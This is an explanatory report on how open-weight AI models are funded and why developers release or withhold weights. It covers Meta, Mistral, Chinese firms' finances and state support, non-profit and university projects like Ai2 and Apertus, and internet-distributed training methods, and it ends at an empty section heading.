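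The benefit is smaller for models because outsiders cannot do the expensive part, pretraining. They contribute adapters, compressed versions and faster software. Models also don't remain the standard for long. Qwen replaced Meta's Llama as the usual base for derivatives within two years of Llama's peak. Developers can usually adapt tools built around one open model to another, since programs like vLLM support both.

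Companies also hope that open work will attract researchers, who like to publish and to see others use what they made. Meta's experience suggests that open work can also make it easier for researchers to leave. Several researchers behind the first Llama model left in 2023, two of them to help found Mistral AI. Those two were well known because of their published work, which presumably helped them attract investors.

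### Customers who want control

A hospital, bank or ministry may be unable to send its data to an American company's servers. With open weights, it can run the model in its own building and keep using it even if the developer closes down or a foreign government cuts off access. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work. In its survey, 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership.

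Mistral has built its business around such customers. It sells access to models through its own service, but it also installs and adapts them on customers' own machines. This makes the free-rider problem less serious, because customers such as ministries also pay for engineers and support, which an inference provider that hosts Mistral's weights cheaply doesn't offer.

Investors have supported the plan. In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. By then Mistral had lost most of its early popularity with developers, so downloads are a poor guide to such a company's success. In October 2026 Mistral announced Mistral Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) describes Mistral Large 4 as a European challenge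 to Chinese dominance of open models.

Mistral still has competitors for the service work. In September 2026, the consulting firm Deloitte started a practice that builds applications on open-weight models for clients. Deloitte can use a permissively licensed Mistral model and keep all of its fees, so the free-rider problem can return in a different form.

Making money from open models is harder for Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first model, Beam, in October 2026. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes Beam and Muse Spark Open as the two models that brought American open weights back towards the frontier. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024, and it raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia. Nvidia has the same interest in Beam as in Nemotron, since people who run either model need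 chips. Reflection sells no chips and has no advertising business, so it has to earn its money from customers who want help with a model they can download for free.

### Small open models, large closed ones

Google and OpenAI sell access to their best models and keep them closed. Google also releases the smaller open-weight Gemma models, and OpenAI releases gpt-oss. A small model can run on a laptop or inside a hospital network, where the company couldn't have sold its main service, so it loses few sales by giving the small model away. Developers who start with the small model may later pay for the large one.

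OpenAI's timing fits this explanation. It released gpt-oss, in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, on 5 August 2025. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger closed model, so anyone who tried gpt-oss and wanted something better could buy it from the same company.

The approach has brought both companies many users at little risk. Lambert and Brand found that gpt-oss quickly overtook the models of long-established open developers such as Mistral in downloads. Gemma has continued to account for about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, even though Google released few open models in the year to March 2026. It is harder to tell whether these users later pay for Gemini or GPT, because downloading weights doesn't require an account with either company.

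### Meta changes its mind, twice

Meta has tried most of these strategies, and it has changed its policy more than any other large developer.

| Date | Model | Can anyone download the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | At first only approved researchers; later versions were open to the public |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Yes |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Yes |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
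| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Yes |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in a letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. He wrote that Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and that Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor again, this time for AI. He expected an open model to attract outside tools and improvements, as the Open Compute Project had. He also argued that giving a model away would give up little advantage, because competitors would soon catch up with it, and wouldn't undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. Finally, he made a public-interest argument, quoted in Fortune (2025), that open source would spread the benefits of AI and stop a few companies from holding all the power.

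A year later, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a July 2025 essay on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Meta was spending heavily to hire for a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 with closed weights. *Life After Llama* calls this a pivot away from Meta's open strategy. Muse Spark led on some medical and image tests but fell short in coding and agent work, so Meta's decision to close it doesn't fit the explanation sometimes given, that companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead.

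The second change came on 10 August 2026, when Meta released Muse Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence. Muse Glimmer is a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Zuckerberg wrote the same day, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon".

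Mozilla was almost certainly referring to this announcement when it wrote in September that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks since its first draft. Mozilla doesn't name the company, but its first edition came out on 14 July, and Meta made its announcement within the next six weeks. Meta had also stopped releasing open weights and then started again, which fits the word "returned".

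Zuckerberg argues in his new letter that the safest way to handle superintelligence is to spread it widely, so that people and institutions can check each other's power. He also wants American open models to lead the world, and asks the government to protect distillation and remove restrictions on training data that foreign developers don't face. Nolan suggests more practical motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, it needed to reassure investors, and openness would distinguish it from those rivals and give it a political argument for government support. PPC Land, which covers the advertising industry, points out that the 6,542-word letter never mentions advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in a single quarter and pays for its computing. Meta can afford to give models away because of that income, but it had the same income available when it kept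 its models closed.

Meta kept its promise on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active. Two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold it in memory. This time Meta used its own licence, which restricts commercial use but still lets many developers use the model for free.

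By then Meta had released two better models, Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder a few days before Muse Spark Open, and had kept both closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance, according to Kitson. That is hard to reconcile with a letter about the dangers of concentrated power. Zuckerberg's sharpest warning was about companies that keep powerful models entirely to themselves, and Meta does offer its closed models to the public. But customers who can use a model only through Meta still depend on Meta, and Zuckerberg had complained about a similar dependence on Apple.

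### Why companies stop

Meta's 2024 case for openness relied on the fact that it didn't sell access to its models. In 2026 it began selling access through a developer service called the Meta Model API. Zuckerberg's August letter also describes a planned auction for people who want to buy more computing power. Once a company sells access to a model, every inference provider with a copy of the weights is a competitor. This competition is probably the strongest commercial reason for a company to stop releasing its best models, and it already applies to Google and OpenAI.

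A second reason is that a short lead has become more valuable. In the 2024 letter, a short lead was a reason to give models away, because others would soon catch up. The 2026 letter still says that competitors copy new ideas within months, but calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". Publishing the newest model's weights would give away some of that advantage. A company can avoid this by waiting, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, but users then receive a model that is already out of date by its developer's standards.

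Safety is the reason companies give most readily for keeping a model closed, and some of the concern is real, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. How much safety affects a particular decision is hard to judge, because a company that wants to protect its sales would also keep its best model closed. Wang's phrase "security and performance" covers both safety and protecting sales.

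The companies least likely to stop giving models away are those that profit wherever the model runs, such as Nvidia, or that can use a licence to prevent others from hosting it, such as Amazon. Start-ups like Reflection are more likely to stop, because their investors will eventually want a return and a closed model is easier to charge for. Meta is the hardest to predict. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would ever publish the weights (Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), so a company that builds a product on Muse Spark Open can't be sure that a newer open version will follow.

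## How do Chinese developers pay for open models?

Chinese companies make most of the open models that developers use on services such as OpenRouter, and some of them lose a lot of money on this work. Z.ai and MiniMax, two start-ups that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, each spent more than twice its revenue on research in the first half of that year. Their shareholders cover the gap. DeepSeek relied on its founder's fortune for its first three years, while Alibaba can pay for Qwen out of a much larger business. The Chinese state also contributes money. Two committees of the US House of Representatives argued in November 2026 that China gives models away so that other countries will depend on them.

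### Alibaba's cloud

Like Amazon, Alibaba can earn money from a free model by renting out the computers that run it. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure. That averages about 63 billion yuan every six months, roughly thirty times what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because Alibaba's data centres also serve customers who never use Qwen, but Alibaba can absorb the cost of a free model much more easily than Z.ai can.

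The strategy probably works better in China than abroad. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), a paper from an Indian policy institute, lists worldwide adoption of Chinese cloud services among the long-term aims of open release. But Alibaba's Qwen models run just as well on an American company's servers. Airbnb, for example, uses customised Qwen models on US-based infrastructure. This gives Alibaba a well-known user, but Airbnb had not paid any Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

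### DeepSeek and Moonshot

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, became rich through High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses computer models to trade. High-Flyer paid for everything at DeepSeek until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek could therefore publish its models without outside investors asking how it would recover the cost.

DeepSeek took outside money for the first time in June 2026, in a round of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists Liang as the largest investor, with 20 billion yuan, followed by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek planned to spend most of the money on computing, staff and model development. The terms were unusually favourable to Liang. The Decoder reports that investors had to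 put their money into a partnership he manages, and that they have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only China's state-backed AI fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Before the round, Liang told investors that research mattered more than short-term profit and that DeepSeek would keep building open-source models.

Investors accepted these terms and soon offered more. Reports differ on DeepSeek's initial target for its second round. Fortune (2026) gave at least 10 billion yuan in July, while 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* ("DeepSeek's Second Funding Round Completed") gave 50 billion. The final total was about 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. According to The Information, an American technology publication cited by 杨 (2026) in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* ("Details of DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Emerge"), DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's best chips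 were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (registered November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 billion | 10 billion |
| Share from state investors | About 2% | About 27% |

Most of these amounts come from press reports, but public records support some of them. Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, invested indirectly in the first round and had to disclose this to its shareholders. Its filing gave the size of the round and a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). For the second round, the Chinese company register shows that a new partnership with 31 outside investors owns 17.265% of DeepSeek.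 If 105.5 billion yuan bought that stake, the company is worth 105.5 ÷ 0.17265, or about 611 billion yuan ($92 billion). The register doesn't confirm the 105.5 billion. The partnership's registered contributions total only 3.4 billion yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) ("DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Funding Completed"), presumably because the rest doesn't count as registered capital.

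Moonshot AI is privately held, so much less is known about its finances. Alibaba paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company in the year to March 2024. The investment firm IDG Capital led a further $500 million round at the end of 2025. At that time, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that the company was in no hurry to list its shares. Moonshot has since become stricter about income, judging by its licence for Kimi K3.

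### What the listed companies' accounts show

Stock exchange rules require Z.ai and MiniMax to publish their results. The figures below come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Z.ai's figures are converted from yuan.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Direct cost of products and services | $104 million | $96 million |
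| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $2.17 | $3.07 |

Z.ai lost 2,072 million yuan on revenue of 954 million, or 2.17 yuan for every yuan of revenue. A year earlier, in 2025, it lost 12.35 yuan per yuan of revenue. That earlier loss included a charge of 429 million yuan on early investors' shares, an accounting item that ended when the company listed, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. Z.ai also publishes an adjusted loss that excludes this charge, payments to staff in shares and the cost of listing. The adjusted loss rose by 12%, to 1,964 million yuan, while revenue grew fivefold.

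Z.ai makes money on the models it hosts, before research costs. Its cloud service brought in 825 million yuan and cost 622 million to provide, a margin of 24.6%. A year earlier, the service made a very small loss. This is encouraging because it shows that customers will pay the original developer even when anyone can download and host its weights. Revenue from installing models on customers' own machines fell, and its share of Z.ai's total revenue dropped from 85% to 13.5%. Z.ai says it became choosier about these projects and that some customers moved to its cloud service. Free weights may also have contributed, because a customer can now hire someone else to do the installation.

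The margin is still far too small to pay for research. Z.ai's gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold) was 252 million yuan, or 12% of its research spending. If the margin and its spending on research, sales and administration stayed the same, Z.ai's revenue would have to grow almost tenfold to cover that spending. But its research spending rose by a third in a year.

Much of the money goes on computing, which Z.ai mostly rents. It attributes the sevenfold rise in its direct costs mainly to computing fees. At the end of June it owed suppliers 1.43 billion yuan for computing, about twice as much as six months earlier and more than its revenue for the half-year. It has tried to control these costs by running models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, and reports that the cost of producing a token has fallen by 80% since the start of the year. MiniMax attributes the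 rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training. Neither company discloses the total cost of training in its interim results.

MiniMax's underlying losses are growing. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but the adjusted loss was $251 million. In the first half of 2026 alone, the adjusted loss was $293 million. MiniMax has a wider range of products than Z.ai, and more than a third of its revenue comes from its own apps, such as the video generator Hailuo. It earns 61% of its revenue outside mainland China.

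For now, the companies can easily cover these losses by raising money from investors. In July 2026 Z.ai sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), thirteen times its first-half loss. MiniMax raised HK$9.5 billion from shares the same month and borrowed another HK$6.5 billion through bonds that lenders can exchange for shares. That was far more than the HK$4.8 billion it raised in its January listing, according to The Standard. The companies can keep publishing unprofitable models for years on this money, but they could not easily raise as much again if investors lost enthusiasm for AI.

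### What the state contributes

*Beijing's AI Playbook* says that leading Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use Chinese models. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

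Chinese records show that state shareholders are becoming more important. In DeepSeek's June round, a state fund supplied 1 billion of about 50 billion yuan, so *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) gave the wrong impression when it said in May that the company's first outside investment had come from the Chinese government. State investors then provided about 28 billion yuan, or 27% of the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom in the company register. State investors provided about 19% of the money across both rounds. Z.ai had state investors earlier, including funds from the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu in March 2025.

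Direct grants are harder to find. Companies often record them as "other income", and Z.ai's other income was only 41 million yuan in the first half of 2026, about 2% of its loss. That figure had increased, which Z.ai attributes mainly to interest on its bank deposits. Some of its subsidiaries qualify for a tax rate of 15% instead of 25%, but this helps little because the company has no profits to tax.

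Subsidised computing may not appear in a developer's accounts. Several Chinese cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's computing bill, and the company may just record a lower cost. The state also helps developers indirectly by supporting chipmakers. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the German research institute MERICS, finds that the government reserves its heaviest support for semiconductors, which require the most capital. Z.ai benefits from that support when it runs models on Chinese chips, even though the money went to the chipmakers.

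Official policy favours open models. The House report cites a directive from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The council used that phrase in its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy on spreading AI through the economy, which supports open-source communities and calls for open-source projects and tools with such influence. The policy also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits and academics' evaluations, but it doesn't require any particular company to publish its weights.

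*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, concludes that state support has been substantial but is not the only cause of China's success with open models, and that developers can't count on it continuing. The accounts fit this view. Z.ai raised nearly as much from professional investors in a single share sale in July as all the state money in both DeepSeek rounds.

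### Starting to charge

Several developers are now trying harder to earn money. Z.ai's average price for access to its models has roughly doubled since the start of 2026, while use of the service has grown more than fortyfold. A JP Morgan analyst quoted by China Daily (2026) put the price rise at 83% by the beginning of April. DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

Some prices have fallen. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as GLM-5.2, although Z.ai reports that it performs better. Mo and Baptista of Reuters reported at the end of August that Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were cutting prices. Developers seem able to charge more when a new model can do work that cheaper ones can't, but competitors soon force the price down.

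Developers can also collect money through licences. Moonshot and MiniMax now require separate agreements from some large commercial users. Like Amazon's licence for Ergo, these agreements give the developer a chance to claim a share of what others earn from its models.

A developer can also withhold the weights of its best model, at least for a while. Alibaba never published the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. In July 2026 it offered a preview of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights soon, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Until then, customers have to get the model from Alibaba. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 but limits its most sensitive cybersecurity services to verified researchers and institutions.

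### A strategy of dependence?

The House committees see free models and later charges as two stages of one plan. They compare AI models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy, who described a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In the committees' view, developers can afford to lose money because the state wants foreign customers to become dependent, and the new licence terms show that the charging stage has begun.

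The developers give other reasons for releasing open models. Z.ai told its shareholders that wide distribution gives its models feedback from real tasks, and that outside security checks help persuade companies to use them. Justin Wong, an engineer who worked on Moonshot's Kimi K2, put reputation first in a July 2025 blog post. Wong added that within a day of K2's release, outsiders had compressed it and adapted it to Apple computers, which Moonshot didn't have enough staff to do. Liang told the Chinese publication Waves (暗涌) in 2024 that open source was more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it helped attract talented people.

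Chinese developers also have practical reasons for open release that matter less to American developers. Many foreign companies won't send their data to a server in China, but some will run a Chinese model on a server they trust. US export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best chips, but foreign inference providers can run the models on their own chips. A Chinese developer therefore gives up fewer sales by releasing a model openly, because it couldn't have served many of those customers anyway.

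Competition within China also explains a good deal of the low prices and heavy losses. War on the Rocks describes price wars so fierce that Chinese commentators call them *neijuan*, or "involution", a struggle that exhausts everyone and leaves nobody better off. It argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as state direction does. A company that keeps its model closed will struggle to find users if a rival publishes a similar one. This would push prices down and cause losses even if the government had no view on open models.

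Much of the evidence in this dispute therefore fits both readings. Start-ups often lose money to gain customers and then raise prices, with or without government backing. The committees' account also allows for both free and expensive models, so neither a price cut nor a price rise can count against it. Evidence about who decided to publish the models, and why, is more useful.

The clearest case is DeepSeek, which published the weights of V3 and R1, the models that made it famous, while High-Flyer was still paying its bills and more than a year before the state fund invested. State investment therefore can't explain why DeepSeek first chose openness, though the government may have influenced it in other ways, since Chinese companies cannot easily refuse government requests. State investment could affect whether DeepSeek stays open, now that state investors have put in so much more, although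 Liang's terms leave nearly all of them without a vote.

Huawei's equipment was expensive to remove because it was physically part of a network, whereas a company that has downloaded a model under the MIT licence can run it indefinitely, hire someone else to host it or replace it with a competitor's. The committees answer that derivatives are hard to trace and that replacing a model can take months of work. This is a fair point about companies that have built a lot of software around one model, but it is less convincing for companies that use a service like OpenRouter, where developers switch models within weeks. A government that mainly wanted to make foreigners dependent would do better to promote models they could use only through Chinese servers.

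The state may also want open models for reasons largely unrelated to foreign customers. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told the House Select Committee that Chinese policymakers are less interested in artificial general intelligence than in putting AI to use. Free models make AI easier to put to use because a Chinese factory can adapt one without paying for its training. Luong, writing for a US congressional commission, argues that factories using open models will produce industrial data that China can use to build further advantages, even without the best chips. Open models also bring international prestige, and Xinhua, the state news agency, presents them as a gift to poorer countries that the West's closed developers have neglected.

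Most likely, the companies had their own reasons to publish, and the state then supported a practice that suited it. Contracts that made funding conditional on releasing weights would be strong evidence for the committees' view. The State Council's policy shows what the government hopes for, and the academy researchers' phrase shows that some people in China think about open models in terms of dependence, but neither shows that companies released models for these reasons.

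If Beijing restricts foreign access to Chinese models, how it does so could provide better evidence. The House report refers to accounts that the government has considered restricting access to the most advanced ones. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported in July that analysts expected tighter rules as Chinese models approached the frontier. If Beijing restricted only the newest and most capable models, security concerns would be enough to explain it, and American companies keep their best models closed partly for the same reason. If it cut off services that foreign customers already relied on, or threatened to during a trade dispute, the committees' account would look much stronger. Either choice would hurt MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad, but neither would remove weights people have already downloaded.

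## What can non-profits, universities, governments and volunteers build?

Non-profits, universities and volunteers can train language models good enough for translation, research and many everyday tasks. They also publish the training data and records that companies usually keep private. But the best corporate open-weight models are more capable, and most of the public grants for this work last five years or less.

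These groups get computing power in different ways. A philanthropist can pay for a permanent laboratory, or a government can lend universities a supercomputer. Some volunteers meet online and borrow whatever chips they can. Others try to train a single model on machines around the world.

### Ai2

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and his money has supported it ever since. In March 2026 it had about 200 staff, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and people had downloaded its 300 or more models and other releases over 33 million times.

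Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, using 1.376 million hours of chip time. The model's technical report puts the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. This covers only one run of a recipe Ai2 had already worked out. In *Open by design* (2026), Ai2 estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. If that was true of Olmo 3, the computing cost about $15 million in total, before salaries.

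In Ai2's tests, the improved Olmo 3.1 Think came close to a corporate model of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Olmo scored 86.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 88.8 for Qwen3. Olmo did better on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) and worse on difficult science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Ai2 used about a sixth as many training tokens as Alibaba. But Qwen3 had come out more than half a year earlier, and companies have since released far larger open models.

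In August 2025 Ai2 won its biggest grant. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a five-year project to build open models for science. Ai2 shares the money, about $30 million a year, with four universities. The first computers came online near Austin, Texas, in May 2026. They use Nvidia's chips, so the gift also serves Nvidia's interest in having researchers build AI on its hardware.

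By then Ai2 had lost many of the people who made Olmo. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 and joined Microsoft. By May, GeekWire had found at least ten former Ai2 staff there, including the core of the Olmo team. The chairman of Ai2's board, Bill Hilf, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

Ai2's funding was changing too. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund would stop covering Ai2's whole annual budget and consider individual proposals instead. They expected it to favor practical uses of AI over building general-purpose models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that it was still developing its own strategy.

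Ai2 was still releasing a lot of work in late 2026, but its new models were mostly small. Olmicro has at most 2.7 billion parameters, and *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent with 4 billion. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate projections. Ai2 doesn't seem to have given up on large models, since in October it released Olmo-core 3, software for training large mixture-of-experts models.

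### Universities with public supercomputers

BLOOM, released in July 2022, showed that a public project could train a model as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of the time. More than 1,000 researchers took part in BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, which Hugging Face organised. French research agencies gave them time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. They trained the 176-billion-parameter model on text in 46 human languages, using 384 Nvidia chips for about three and a half months.

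Meta's first Llama models overtook BLOOM within a year. They were smaller, but Meta had trained them on at least a trillion tokens. BLOOM had trained on only about 366 billion, which is little for a model of its size. BigScience had computing time for one big run and never trained a successor on the same scale.

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, has allocated 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 to the programme behind Apertus, and the programme also gets free time on the Alps supercomputer. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million GPU-hours for the larger model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) puts the whole project's allocation at 9 million GPU-hours.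 At Ai2's rate of $2 per GPU-hour, that allocation would be worth $18 million, not far short of the programme's cash grant.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026. It handles images and audio, and its logged training runs took only about 2 million GPU-hours because the team started from the existing weights. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports four million downloads of Apertus, at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than a hundred derivatives. The canton of Ticino is moving to Apertus to translate official documents, because its migration office handles personal papers in several languages and can't send them to just any company. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own machines to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

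For other work, Apertus is well behind. Ai2 compared the original 70-billion-parameter version with Qwen2.5 32B, an older Alibaba model less than half its size. Apertus scored 9.7 on a set of programming problems, compared with 49.9 for Qwen2.5, and 70.2 on MMLU, compared with 84.6. Liip, a Zurich software agency, found version 1.5 better than the original but hadn't used Apertus in a client project by September. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes Apertus and uses it extensively, estimated the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

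Universities also lack the user feedback and public-facing servers that companies get from running a popular service. Feedback helps a developer find and correct bad answers. The Apertus team now gets some from people who use Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss email company Proton, and choose to share their feedback (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). When Apertus came out, a separate project called Public AI had to find more than 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters so that people around the world could try it.

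The European Union has spread its money more widely. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres and a three-year budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU. The budget averages about €600,000 a year per partner, though the project also gets time on public supercomputers. The project aims to build open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Its early releases included 38 models in different languages, made with another European project, HPLT. Each has 2.15 billion parameters, which makes them more useful for comparing training data than for demanding work.

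### EleutherAI

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to make an open equivalent of GPT-3. They had to borrow chips, first from Google and later from the cloud company CoreWeave. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, one of the largest open-weight language models at the time. The group became a non-profit institute in 2023, with about 20 staff and donations from Hugging Face, Stability AI and others.

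EleutherAI's datasets and tools have lasted better than its models. The Pile, released in December 2020, collected about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, and many companies and universities trained models on it. Publishing the data also exposed EleutherAI to complaints. One source, Books3, consisted largely of pirated books, and its host removed it in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group objected. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of that size. This is good evidence that a developer can make a decent small model without unlicensed text, but it doesn't show that the same is true of large models.

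EleutherAI also maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free program that runs standard tests on models in the same way each time. Small differences in a question's wording can change a model's score, so researchers need a common program to compare results.

### Training over the internet

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different pieces of text. At each step, every group computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. The groups average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, which keeps the copies identical. They can't start the next step until they have done this.

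This requires fast connections. A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 10 billion numbers, which take up 40 gigabytes at 32 bits each. A connection of one gigabit per second, which is good for an office, needs at least 320 seconds to send the gradient. If each step needs 20 seconds of calculation, the chips are idle more than 90% of the time. Links inside a data centre can be hundreds of times faster.

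In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs much less communication:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy for many steps, say 100, without contacting the others.
3. It then subtracts the old weights from the new ones, which gives the total change over those 100 steps.
4. The sites exchange these changes, often rounded to fewer bits.
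5. They average the changes, use the average to update the original weights, and start again from the result.

If the sites round each number to 8 bits, one exchange is 10 gigabytes. Ordinary training would have sent 40 gigabytes a hundred times, which is 400 times as much data. In the example above, the sites would calculate for 33 minutes and then communicate for 80 seconds. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and if they drift too far, their average can be worse than the separate copies.

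Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used this approach for INTELLECT-1 in 2024. Up to 112 H100 chips on three continents worked on it at once, and the chips were busy for 83% of the time even when sites on different continents took part. The finished model was roughly as good as open models from 2023. Not everything that such companies release comes from distributed training, however:

| Model | What the developer trained | Where |
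|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | A new model, 10 billion parameters | Sites on three continents |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | Further training of Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Scattered machines wrote practice answers; a central group updated the weights |
| Hermes 4 (2025) | Further training of Llama 3.1, up to 405 billion parameters | One cluster |
| INTELLECT-3 (2025) | Further training of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion parameters | One cluster of 512 chips |
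| Covenant-72B (2026) | A new model, 72 billion parameters | Sites connected over the internet |

Hermes 4 is from Nous Research, another American start-up. Nous has developed its own methods for distributed training and a network called Psyche to run them on, but it trained its largest Hermes model on an ordinary cluster.

Covenant-72B was the largest new model trained over the internet when it came out in March 2026. It grew out of Bittensor, a network that pays participants in cryptocurrency. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. To catch useless or harmful updates, the organisers' software checked whether each one improved the model's predictions before rewarding the sender. Each site sent only its largest changes to the model, which reduced internet traffic.

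Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. It is nearly the same size as the larger Apertus model but was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, so it needed roughly a thirteenth as much computation. People with ordinary home computers couldn't join the runs. Each site needed a server with several data-centre chips and fast links between them, because the chips holding one copy of a large model have to exchange data constantly. The method is therefore more useful for combining small clusters than for enlisting millions of home users. INTELLECT-2 was easier to join because machines that generate practice answers don't have to exchange gradients.

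### What researchers do with the extra material

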